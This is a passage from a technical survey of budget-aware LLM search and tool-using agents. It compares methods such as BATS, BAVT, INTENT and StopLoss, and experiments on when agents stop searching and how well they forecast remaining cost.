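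The agents with and without BATS had the same limits, but the one with BATS made far more calls. It averaged 87.3 searches and 13.6 page visits per BrowseComp question, at a cost of about $1.10. The ordinary agent averaged 14.2 searches and 1.4 visits, at a cost of 9.9 cents. BATS doubled the accuracy for 11 times the money, and each additional correct answer cost more than $8. The result doesn't show that BATS is more economical, though that may be a good price for a question that would take a person hours to answer.

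Results from simpler versions of the system show where the gain on BrowseComp comes from.

| Version, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12.6% |
| Ordinary agent with Budget Tracker | 14.6% |
| BATS, stopping at the first accepted answer | 18.7% |
| Full BATS, using the leftover budget for fresh attempts | 24.6% |

Almost half of the 12-point gain comes from the last step. This part must come mainly from questions on which the verifier first accepted a wrong answer, because the version that stops early differs from the other only in what happens after the verifier accepts an answer. Liu and colleagues present it as a benefit of verification, since the verifier explains what went wrong and redirects the agent, but the version that stops early can also continue or change direction until the verifier accepts an answer. With a better verifier, the fresh attempts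 would have fewer wrong answers to correct.

To test planning and verification, Liu and colleagues removed them, separately and together, from the version that stops early. On BrowseComp, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 17.0% without planning, to 15.4% without verification, and to 14.6% without either, the same as with Budget Tracker alone. Planning mattered more than verification on BrowseComp-ZH, where accuracy fell from 39.1% to 34.6% without planning and to 37.7% without verification. On HLE-Search, the version with neither scored 1.5 points higher than the version that lacked only planning, but that difference is just three questions, too few to mean anything.

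### One long run or several parallel runs

A developer with money left over can extend one run or start several. Liu and colleagues tried a simple form of each. To extend a run, the harness sent the agent a message after every proposed answer, saying that some budget remained and that it should look at other sources. The run ended once the agent had responded five times in a row without using a tool. For parallel runs, the harness limited each run to 50 calls per tool, and a model picked the most common answer. Both methods helped the ordinary agent, and both worked better with Budget Tracker at the same cost. Without the tracker, the extended run eventually stopped improving.

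BATS extends a run in a more structured way by starting each attempt with notes from the previous ones. On 200 BrowseComp questions, it was more accurate than parallel runs with a majority vote at every spending level tested. On BrowseComp-ZH, the version that stops at the first accepted answer passed 37% accuracy at about 23 cents per question, while parallel runs needed more than 50 cents for similar accuracy.

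Parallel runs waste calls because they can't use one another's results. Ten runs may all start with the same unhelpful search, whereas a second attempt in BATS can avoid it. A majority vote also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If two of ten runs find the right answer, the vote selects it when the other eight all give different wrong answers, but not when three of them give the same plausible wrong answer.

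Parallel runs finish sooner, and a misleading summary from one can't affect another. The comparison with BATS doesn't isolate the effect of working in sequence, because BATS also adds planning and verification. An agent that extends its run without a good way to judge its progress may continue down the wrong path.

### Searching a tree of partial runs

A harness can also keep several unfinished runs and decide after each call which one to extend. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*. They criticise BATS for managing budgets only at the level of whole attempts, so that a failing attempt can use many calls before anything intervenes. This is partly fair, because the BATS verifier waits for a proposed answer, although the agent does revise its plan as it goes.

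In BAVT, each node of the tree is a search state, which consists of the question and everything found along one path. The same model acts as a generator, which proposes the next search, and as a critic, which scores how much the result helped. The critic estimates Δ, the change in value since the previous step, because models tend to be overconfident when they judge their own work as a whole. The new state's value is the old value plus Δ, kept within a fixed range.

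If the value reaches a set threshold, the model writes an answer. If the last call raised the value but not to the threshold, the model goes deeper along the same path. If the call didn't help, the model tries a different line of search.

The harness also has to choose which node to extend. It calculates r, the share of the call budget or the token budget that remains, whichever is smaller. A node with value V then receives the weight

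w = V^(1/r),

and the harness picks nodes at random in proportion to their weights. Suppose two nodes have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, r is 1 and the better node has a 67% chance of selection. With half left, its chance is 80%, and with a fifth left it is 97%. The search therefore explores several paths at first and concentrates on the best one as the budget runs down. If the calls run out before any path has produced an answer, the harness forces one from the most promising unfinished path.

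Li and colleagues tested BAVT on four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, with a fixed copy of Wikipedia as the source. They compared it with parallel runs and a majority vote under limits of 5, 10 and 20 calls. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, BAVT answered 33.8% of the questions correctly with 5 calls, while parallel runs reached 19.4% with 5 calls and 33.4% with 20. With Qwen3-30B, BAVT reached 38.6% with 5 calls, while parallel runs stayed at about 29% whatever the limit, because the model tended to repeat the same mistakes.

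The next table shows the effect of each part of the method for GPT-OSS-20B with 10 calls.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Parallel runs with a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree, choosing nodes at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with the critic | 30.9% |
| Tree with the critic and budget-dependent selection | 38.8% |

Tree search without guidance did worse than parallel runs because it spread a small budget over too many paths. Adding the critic made it better than parallel runs, and taking the remaining budget into account added another 7.9 points.

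BAVT's advantage at 5 calls may come partly from the forced answer. Li and colleagues describe the majority vote as counting only completed runs, and few runs can finish within 5 calls and 2,000 output tokens. The token limit also covers only the text that the model writes, not the text that the critic has to read, so a quarter of the calls doesn't necessarily mean a quarter of the cost. The paper doesn't compare BAVT directly with BATS.

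Li and colleagues also prove that BAVT will produce an answer with any desired probability below 100% if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that on at least one path, every step raises the value by a minimum amount. It shows that the value will reach the threshold for answering, but the answer could still be wrong if the critic overvalues it.

Later methods also adjust the search to the budget. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, start from a similar tree and score three actions: searching, breaking the question into parts and answering. Each score estimates the benefit per unit of budget, with a penalty on further searching when little remains. This penalty accounted for most of the improvement in their tests. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) argues that standard tree search explores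 too much when only a few evaluations are possible. Its method creates a new branch only when a node's score justifies it, and achieved an average relative improvement of 5.5% over earlier tree searches across tasks such as code generation.

### Planning purchases under a strict budget

When tools vary widely in price, an agent may be unable to finish a task because it paid for the wrong tool call first. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, using 765 tasks from the StableToolBench benchmark. Each task had a budget of 50 credits, and tools were priced at random between 5 and 50 credits per call, so the budget covered only one or two calls at the average price.

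GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%, even though both were shown the prices and their remaining credit. A harness can prevent this by refusing any call that costs more than the remaining credit, but the agent can still spend most of its credit on a poor first choice.

The INTENT system checks the whole plan before allowing a paid tool call. When the agent proposes a call, a small model trained on records of past tool use generates a plausible successful response. The agent continues from this response to its next call, and the process repeats until it is ready to answer. The harness then has a list of the calls the agent would make if every call succeeded. No real tool has run yet, so the agent has spent no credits.

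A second trained model estimates the probability ρ that each call will give the agent what it wants. If the agent repeats a failed call until it works, and every try has the same chance of success, a call with price c will cost c/ρ on average. INTENT allows the proposed call if the agent can afford it and if

γ · Σ cₖ/ρₖ ≤ B,

where B is the remaining budget and the sum covers all the calls in the imagined plan. The factor γ controls caution. The experiments used 0.5, partly because an agent may learn something from a failed attempt or switch tools instead of repeating the same call.

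In one example, a user asks for several of Google's financial statements. An agent given the prices but not INTENT buys the cash flow statement for 38 credits and then the balance sheet for 23, which puts it 11 over budget. With INTENT, the agent proposes the same first purchase. The predictor gives the call a 35% chance of success, so its expected cost is about 109 credits. A planned income statement adds about 11. Half the total, 60, exceeds the budget, so INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the predicted plan and probabilities.

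The agent then proposes a cash flow tool that costs 7 credits but has a 2% chance of success, so its expected cost is 350 credits. INTENT blocks this one too. The third proposal, a more reliable tool for 9 credits, passes the check. The agent then buys the income statement for 11 credits and the balance sheet for 23, for a total of 43.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved without overspending, and their token use as a multiple of what an agent with no information about costs would use.

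| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano | Tokens (mini / nano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and remaining credit in the prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| Depth-first search with a strict limit | 44.9% | 57.2% | 1.14 / 1.08 |
| BATS, adapted to a single money budget | 53.0% | 52.8% | 4.13 / 5.76 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% | 1.70 / 2.40 |

INTENT solved the most tasks with both models and used less than half as many tokens as BATS. However, the comparison is only limited evidence of how BATS performs in its original setting. Liu, Tian and colleagues had to replace BATS's separate limits on searches and page visits with one budget for many differently priced tools, and the way BATS sorts clues was meant for research questions.

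A simpler system might provide much of INTENT's advantage. When the researchers replaced the trained predictor with each tool's average success rate in past records, GPT-4.1 mini's result fell only from 63.8% to 62.7%, a difference of about eight tasks. When they dropped the imagined plan and checked only the next call, the result fell to 60.2%. A developer with good records of which tools work could try these versions first.

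The random prices also favour a planner that looks for cheap substitutes. A tool that cost 45 credits was on average no better than one that cost 10, so an agent lost little by avoiding expensive tools. In a real market, a costly data service may be more reliable than a free search, so the agent would more often have to decide whether the better tool is worth most of its budget.

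## Stopping at the deadline or stopping on the evidence

An agent can stay within its budget and still waste most of it on a source that no longer helps. The BrowseComp agents usually stopped long before their limits. Other agents search until their last permitted action, even when they identify the results as useless.

### Three policies with the same score

Suppose an agent has eight actions, including the one it uses to answer. Its search tool is broken and returns only irrelevant text, so it has to answer from memory, which gives the right answer to one question in five. It could stop at a fixed count and answer after five results, whatever they contain. It could wait for the deadline and answer on its last action. Or it could stop on the evidence and answer after five useless results in a row.

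An agent would answer 20% of the questions correctly under any of these policies, so its success rate can't show which policy it follows. The differences appear only when conditions change. The table shows the action on which the agent answers.

| Policy | Broken tool, 8 actions | Broken tool, 16 actions | One useful result, then only useless ones, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 6th | 6th | 6th |
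| Deadline | 8th | 16th | 8th |
| Evidence | 6th | 6th | 7th |

Doubling the budget identifies the deadline policy, because only that policy's stopping point moves. Distinguishing a policy that stops after a fixed number of steps from one that stops on the evidence requires changing the results. If the first result is useful, the run of five useless ones starts one step later, so the evidence-driven agent answers one step later, while the fixed-step agent answers at the same step as before.

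An agent that waits for the deadline makes seven useless searches with the smaller budget and fifteen with the larger one. Raising its announced limit therefore makes every unanswerable question more expensive for a developer who pays for searches.

### A search tool that fails on purpose

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested which of these policies agents follow. They used two-hop questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two different paragraphs. The agent could search ten paragraphs per question, two of which held the necessary facts, and had eight actions, including its answer.

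The harness made the tool fail by replacing a result with a paragraph from another question. Depending on the condition, the tool always failed, never failed, failed from the third result onward, or recovered after one, two or three failures. An agent would do badly if it gave up immediately when the tool was going to recover, or never gave up when it wasn't.

To find out how the agent judged each result, the researchers also copied the conversation at each decision point and asked the model in that copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent's own run didn't include this exchange, so the question couldn't influence its next action.

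They tested seven agents. Three used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model): Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The others used Qwen3-32B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search.

Every model with recorded judgments called a permanently failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. When they first retrieved a paragraph with the necessary facts, four of the models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

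After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents then answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, or 40%.

The agents might have continued because they expected further searches to pay off. Zhang and colleagues asked the three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Some estimates were too high and others too low, and the models often acted against them. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering.

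Others have found a similar gap in the decision to use a tool at all, which *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) calls a "knowing-doing gap". In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity whether a question needed a tool, more accurately than the model's written reasoning did. Using this signal to control the agent cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. Prompts that discouraged tool calls also suppressed necessary ones.

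### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent that answers more often after five failures than after one isn't necessarily stopping on the evidence. If the tool fails from the start, five failures also mean that five steps have passed, so the agent may be responding to the step count instead. A simulated agent that ignored the results and used only the step count to decide when to answer scored +0.50 on a measure of this kind.

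Zhang and colleagues therefore use a time-matched contrast, written Δ, which compares runs at the same step. Take 100 runs in which the agent has seen five results and judged them all useless. Take another 100 in which it has also seen five results, but judged the second one useful and the last three useless. If it answers next in 40 runs of the first group and 10 of the second, then

Δ = 40/100 − 10/100 = +0.30.

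An agent that follows a clock or a deadline answers equally often in both groups, so its Δ is zero. A negative Δ means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful. That may be sensible, but it shows that a long series of failures isn't what makes the agent stop.

The published values combine decisions after three to six results. An agent that waits for five useless results does nothing different after three or four, so it scores well below 1 even if it follows that rule perfectly (+0.38 in a simulation). The four ordinary open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 without help.

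### Remedies in the prompt

The original prompt included neither the eight-action limit nor the rule that unanswered questions counted as wrong, so the agents had some reason to continue. Zhang and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt.

Allowing the models to answer from memory barely affected Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often much too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

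A stronger prompt combined this permission with the action limit, a countdown and a warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong. The small models answered more often with this prompt, but when the tool failed permanently, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the last action. The researchers then doubled the budget. The next table shows the results for the permanently failing tool. The median covers only the questions that the agent answered.

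| Model | Median answering action, 8 / 16 actions | Tool calls per question, 8 / 16 actions | Correct, 8 / 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 16 | 6.8 / 13.4 | 9.0% / 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 / 16 | 7.0 / 14.4 | 5.7% / 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 / 16 | 5.8 / 12.0 | 20.3% / 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 / 7 | 4.6 / 6.7 | 33.0% / 34.7% |

The small models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls. More searching could hardly have helped with a tool that never worked. But average success across this tool, a working tool and one that recovered after two failures also rose by less than two points. Qwen3-32B stopped earlier, but its Δ was zero, so it seems to have followed something closer to a fixed schedule.

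Another prompt explicitly told the agent to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule in part (Δ = +0.09 and +0.08, respectively). Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often answered early regardless of what they had found. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed the rule only partly, and still left 43% of the questions unanswered when the tool never worked.

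The researchers also tested a scoring rule, stated in the prompt, that gave one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each call. The small models still mostly answered on the last action, while Qwen3-32B stopped partly on the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question, and its overall success rose from 52% to 66%. That was about five percentage points higher than with the enforced rule described below, although improved handling of badly formatted outputs gave the newer runs a small advantage. The deduction was an effective remedy for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the model answered with little regard to the evidence.

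Losing count of useless results doesn't explain the small models' behaviour either. When the harness displayed the number of consecutive useless results at every step and asked the agent to weigh its options, Δ stayed between −0.24 and −0.14. Reluctance to give up without an answer also doesn't explain it. In another test, the agent could switch to a slower backup search that always worked. Qwen3-32B had switched by the fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%.

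### Enforcing the rule in the harness

The harness can apply the stopping rule itself. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the harness withdrew the search tools, so the agent could only answer. Success with a permanently failing tool rose for every model, from 0% to 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The next table shows success averaged over all six conditions.

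| Model | No help | Budget stated | Rule enforced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

A stated budget raised success for all four models, even though it produced late answers. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate was nine points higher with the stated budget than with the enforced rule, because its main fault was answering too early, and a rule that ends searches can't correct that. For the other three models, the two methods' success rates were too close to separate. If success were the only measure, as in the tests of Budget Tracker, a stated budget would look as good as a rule based on the evidence.

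When the tool failed permanently, Qwen3-8B with only the stated budget made 5.8 calls under the eight-action budget and 12.0 under the sixteen-action one. With both remedies, it made 4.3 and 4.4 calls, respectively.

Part of the enforced rule's benefit comes from making the agent answer. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the agent's judgments with random signals, with "useless" appearing about as often as before. This version still improved Qwen2.5-7B by 3.4 points, compared with 4.5 under the real rule, and Llama-3.1-8B by 3.5 points, compared with 6.4. It improved Qwen3-8B by only half a point, compared with 2.6. Accurate judgments therefore help, but stopping at arbitrary moments would account for more than half the gain in two of the three small models.

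A simple program that marked a result as useless if it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the model's judgments, possibly because paragraphs about an unrelated subject are easy to spot.

Asking the model to judge every result also adds three to five model calls per question. For three of the four models in the table, the harness could avoid nearly all of these calls by searching the agent's reasoning for phrases that dismissed a result, with almost no drop in success. This didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down a judgment.

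The threshold of five suits this experiment, in which the tool recovers after at most three failures or not at all. When the researchers set the tool to recover after exactly five failures, the rule ended the search just before the tool began to work. Success fell from 41% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 43% to 29% for Qwen3-32B. A developer would need records of how long real outages last to choose a better threshold.

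A harness can correct an agent that stops too late or too early. The controller in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) ends a search after several consecutive results of little value. It can also prompt the agent to take one more step if it tries to stop while recent results are still useful. This second check depends on the model's confidence in the correct answer, so it can't work unless that answer is already known.

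Training might reduce the need for such controls. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained to imitate successful runs may learn to stop when a conversation is long, because long conversations usually contain enough information. They instead train on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In a medical example, the model learns to stop when the conversation includes the question and answer that make a diagnosis possible, and to continue when a less informative exchange replaces them. Both conversations are the same length, so the model can't use length to decide. In their tests on medical diagnosis and mathematics, this method improved both success and efficiency over other fine-tuning methods.

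### Prices and remaining calls across many questions

Zhang and colleagues used only one price, and their budget covered a single question. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026) varied the price and spread one budget over 500 requests to describe a person, place or thing. For each request, the model decided whether to search the web before answering. The paper tested six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

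The budget was always an imaginary $10,000, enough for 400 searches at $25 each or 200 at $50. Every prompt stated the price per search, the total budget, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version also stated how many searches remained, while the other left the model to work this out. For example, after 120 searches at $50 each, the model would have to subtract $6,000 from $10,000 and divide by 50 to find that it had 80 left.

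When the prompt stated the remaining budget, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still tended to overspend by requesting searches after the prompt stated that none remained. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B and another version of Qwen3-30B often exceeded it even at prices above $50. When the models had to calculate the remaining budget themselves, none of the six limited its searches effectively.

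Staying within a limit, like a success rate, doesn't show that an agent is responding to the limit, so some of the apparent compliance may be accidental. With no budget in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 152 of the 500 items, so it would have stayed within the budget at any price up to about $65 without changing its behaviour. Gemma3-27B normally searched for 462 and would have had to search for fewer at any price above about $21.

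The models were also poor at choosing which items to search for. Wu and colleagues found that each model's searches consistently yielded less benefit than the best possible selection would have. Giving the models information about cost slightly reduced the benefit for most of them and substantially reduced it for Mistral and Llama.

This comparison is demanding because the ideal selection uses hindsight, while a model that sees one item at a time can't know whether a later one will need the search more. The harness also counted searches without enforcing the limit, so models could exceed it without consequence. But neither point explains why a model would request a search after reading that it had none left.

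### How far the results generalise

Zhang and colleagues repeated their main tests on 300 new questions and found the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in a fact-checking task, where the enforced rule raised success by 13 to 20 points for the small models. A random guess is right half the time in that task, so there is more to gain from making an agent answer.

The artificial failures are a greater concern, because real search engines tend to return text on the right subject that lacks the necessary fact. When the researchers replaced results with related but unhelpful paragraphs, the open models labeled them useless 84% to 97% of the time. After five such labels, the models answered 2% to 23% of questions. The gap was still large, though for most models it was smaller than with unrelated text.

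Most of the detailed tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently. Without help, it answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool never worked. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared runs in which the tool began failing at different points. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than from the third result (95% interval, 5 to 18 points). The difference was 21 points for a simulated agent that always stopped after five useless results.

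Sonnet therefore stopped partly on the evidence without prompting, though it still used up its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had intervened. Averaged over all six conditions, the rule raised Sonnet's success by only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues used stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1, only to label data. Those models may follow the evidence more closely, but the experiments didn't test this.

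More reasoning didn't reliably help. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the share of questions it answered from 11% to 97% when the tool never worked. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47% of the questions before seeing any real result.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, while raising its limit from 0 to 19 rounds of searching. Accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven, while the cost per correct response kept rising. Some of the later searches were therefore wasted, but these results don't show whether the model was following a clock, a deadline or its judgment of what it had found.

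Short factual questions also don't reveal the opposite fault of stopping too early, which is common in open-ended research. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to settle on the first defensible idea after one shallow pass. Prompting them to draw on other fields changed where they started but not when they stopped. An external loop worked better, and in one case it kept an agent from finishing when its result was no better than the baseline, allowing for chance variation. A rule that only ends searches early would not help these agents.

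### When using the whole allowance is rational

Waiting for the deadline can be the right policy. If unused calls earn nothing and a wrong answer costs no more than a missing one, an agent has no reason to stop early. Let p be the chance that it is right if it answers now, and q the chance that one more search reveals the answer. If it searches once more and then answers, its chance of being right is

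q + (1 − q)p = p + q(1 − p).

This is never lower than p, as long as the extra result doesn't mislead the agent. Even a 1% chance that the tool will recover justifies another free search. Zhang and colleagues accept that answering at a known deadline doesn't reduce success when calls are free. The tree search of Li and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same reasoning. It normally keeps exploring after finding an answer, until the budget runs out, because another path may lead to a better one.

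By this argument, an agent should answer before its time is up, because under this scoring even a guess is better than no answer. That supports the agents that knew their budget and answered on the last action, but not agents that never answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of actions without answering on nearly every question when the tool never worked, but the original prompt hadn't told it about the limit or the scoring, so its behaviour may reflect missing information more than poor judgment.

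If each call costs c, another search is worthwhile only when q(1 − p) > c, where q is the chance that the search reveals the answer and p is the chance of being right from memory. With p = 0.2 and c = 0.05, q must be above 6.25%. A tool that has just failed five times in a row may well have a smaller chance than that, yet the small models tended to search until the deadline even when the prompt stated this price.

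The assumption about wrong answers also fails in many real uses. Xie and colleagues included questions with no valid answer, such as who won a World Cup that hasn't taken place. They compared nine models with and without search, and on average the models correctly declined 54.7% of these questions without search and 47.7% with it. For o4-mini, the share fell further as the search limit rose. If a confident wrong answer does more harm than admitting ignorance, more searches can do harm even when they are free.

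## Whether agents can forecast what a task still needs

To decide whether to continue, ask for more turns or give up, an agent needs to know how much budget is left and how much the task still needs. The harness can track the remaining budget, but what the task still needs has to be forecast because it depends on work the agent hasn't done yet.

Suppose a coding agent has 12 turns left. If the repair needs 8 more, the agent should carry on. If it needs 20, the agent should ask for an extension or cut the work down to something it can finish. If the agent cannot solve the task at all, it should stop and save the 12 turns. To choose correctly, the agent needs both the turn counter and a forecast of what the task still needs. The counter shows 12 in all three cases, and an agent that expects to need 20 turns has no reason to ask for more unless it knows that only 12 remain.

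Gao and Peng's harness granted its extension automatically, so no agent had to decide whether to ask for one.

### Asking for a forecast at every turn

Lin and colleagues built the simulated warehouse described earlier, an example of external budgets, to test forecasting. They first let an agent work on a task with no budget imposed, and record each turn, the resources it used and the outcome. They then replay the recording up to the end of each turn except the last, add a summary of the resources used so far, and ask the same model for a forecast. The model gives either an interval for the resources the agent will still use or the answer "impossible", meaning that the agent can no longer succeed within the budget.

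Because the forecasts are made on a replay of a recorded run, they don't use up the run's tokens or change how the agent works. But the recording shows only one of many ways the run could have continued, so even an ideal forecaster would sometimes need a wide interval.

If the run succeeded and R units of cost really remained, an interval from L to H scores

S = 1[L ≤ R ≤ H] · max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R).

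The first factor is 1 if the interval contains R and 0 otherwise. The second is larger for narrower intervals. If 100 units remain, the interval 80 to 120 scores 1 × (1 − 40/100) = 0.6. The interval 50 to 90 is equally narrow but scores 0 because it misses the true value. The interval 40 to 160 also scores 0 because its width, 120, exceeds the 100 units that remain. A verdict of "impossible" on a successful run scores 0.

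The study covered five models and four environments: SWE-bench, the warehouse, factual questions that require searching, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get them permanently stuck. Each model forecast its own runs, 64 on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

### Solving a task and forecasting its cost

The models that solved the most tasks were not always the best forecasters. These are the results on SWE-bench.

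| Model | Tasks solved | Intervals containing the true cost | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 0.115 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 0.021 |

GPT-5.2 Instant's intervals contained the true cost most often, but it scored lower on average than either Claude model, which suggests that many of its intervals were wide.

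Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between solving tasks and forecasting, although different passages of the paper give this figure for different measures of forecasting. In the three environments other than the warehouse, which has no success rate, the published results give a correlation of about 0.44 between the share of tasks a model solved and the share of its intervals that contained the amount actually used. Both correlations are too weak for a model's success rate to be a good guide to how well it forecasts.

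In every environment, each model's wrong forecasts were more often too low than too high. Weaker models tended to make more optimistic forecasts. Part of the bias may come from failed runs, which the comparison appears to include. A forecast based on the agent finding a fault within five turns will be too low if the agent never finds it and keeps looking.

The models were also late to predict failure. On failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. Seeing more of a run didn't always improve the verdicts. On a 100-point accuracy scale (macro-F1), Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on Sokoban rose from 40 after the first turn to 62 over all turns, while Qwen3-235B's on SWE-bench fell from 48 to 35.

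In the warehouse, the researchers compared the models with simple extrapolation, which assumes that the agent will keep spending at its average rate. If it has spent $100,000 in 4 of 11 turns, the rule predicts another $175,000. The models usually forecast storage better than this rule, but for spending the rule was often about as accurate. A harness can do this arithmetic with very little computation, but it needs the total number of turns, which isn't known in advance in most coding and search tasks.

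### What training improved

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the cost of Sokoban puzzles. They trained it first on 794 worked examples, then with reinforcement learning using a reward based on the interval score. After training on the examples alone, its accuracy at telling feasible from impossible cases rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were impossible, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model's low initial accuracy probably reflects unusable answers as well as bad forecasts, which fits the researchers' view that it mostly had to learn the answer format.

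The predicted intervals improved less, containing the true token use 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both stages. The typical midpoint was still off by 28%. Wider intervals would easily have contained the true value more often. When the researchers trained the model on intervals extending 1,000 tokens either side of the true value, about 90% or more of its answers contained it, but an agent could hardly plan with an interval that wide when the whole budget was 2,500 tokens.

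The 47% applies only to this model and puzzle. After separate training, the same model reached 57% on the search questions and 79% on warehouse spending, but 0% on SWE-bench. Trained forecasters kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on a different task. Developers who want usable forecasts would probably have to train the forecaster on records of similar work.

### Stopping on a verdict of "impossible"

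The simplest use of these forecasts is to end a run the first time the model labels it impossible. Applied to the recordings, this rule saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures are totals across environments, and results in individual environments differed widely.

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | Wrong "impossible" verdicts, all models |
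|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0% to 19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 |

The warehouse accounts for nearly all the mistakes and the largest savings, but it is also the least natural test. The agent there simply tries to make money and is given no target. After the runs finished, the researchers assigned each one a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half the runs met them, and counted the rest as failures.

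GPT-5.2 Instant made 176 wrong verdicts in the warehouse. Each run had ten forecasts, so the rule would have stopped at least 18 of the model's 64 successful warehouse runs, or 28%. Those 18 runs are only about 4% of its 448 runs across all environments.

The SWE-bench result is more encouraging, since none of the models gave a wrong "impossible" verdict in its sample of 512 forecasts. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs there, and the rule stopped 5 to 12 of them.

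### When watching for failure pays for itself

These savings leave out the cost of asking for the forecasts. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a condition that includes it. Let g be the share of spending that early stops avoid, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original spending, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Monitoring multiplies the cost per solved task by

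(1 − g + m)/(1 − r),

which is below 1 only if g > m + r.

In one test, Claude Opus 5 monitored a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 was the best judge of failure in the study, and stopping runs early avoided 16.0% of the original spending. But its checks cost 44.9% of that spending, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The average cost per solved task therefore rose by about 35%, since (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043) ≈ 1.35.

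Liang and colleagues' monitor combines five small models trained on the outcomes of nearly 5,000 earlier runs. Starting at step 5, it reads the three most recent actions and results every third step. Each check costs about 0.025 cents. In replays of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor stopped 5% of the failed runs and 1% of the successful ones, and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%.

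On part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more, the same monitor and threshold lowered the cost per solved task by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. A developer who needs the tasks solved would probably reject that tradeoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor stopped no runs. A threshold that is safe for one agent and set of tasks may be useless or harmful for another.

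### Using records of past runs

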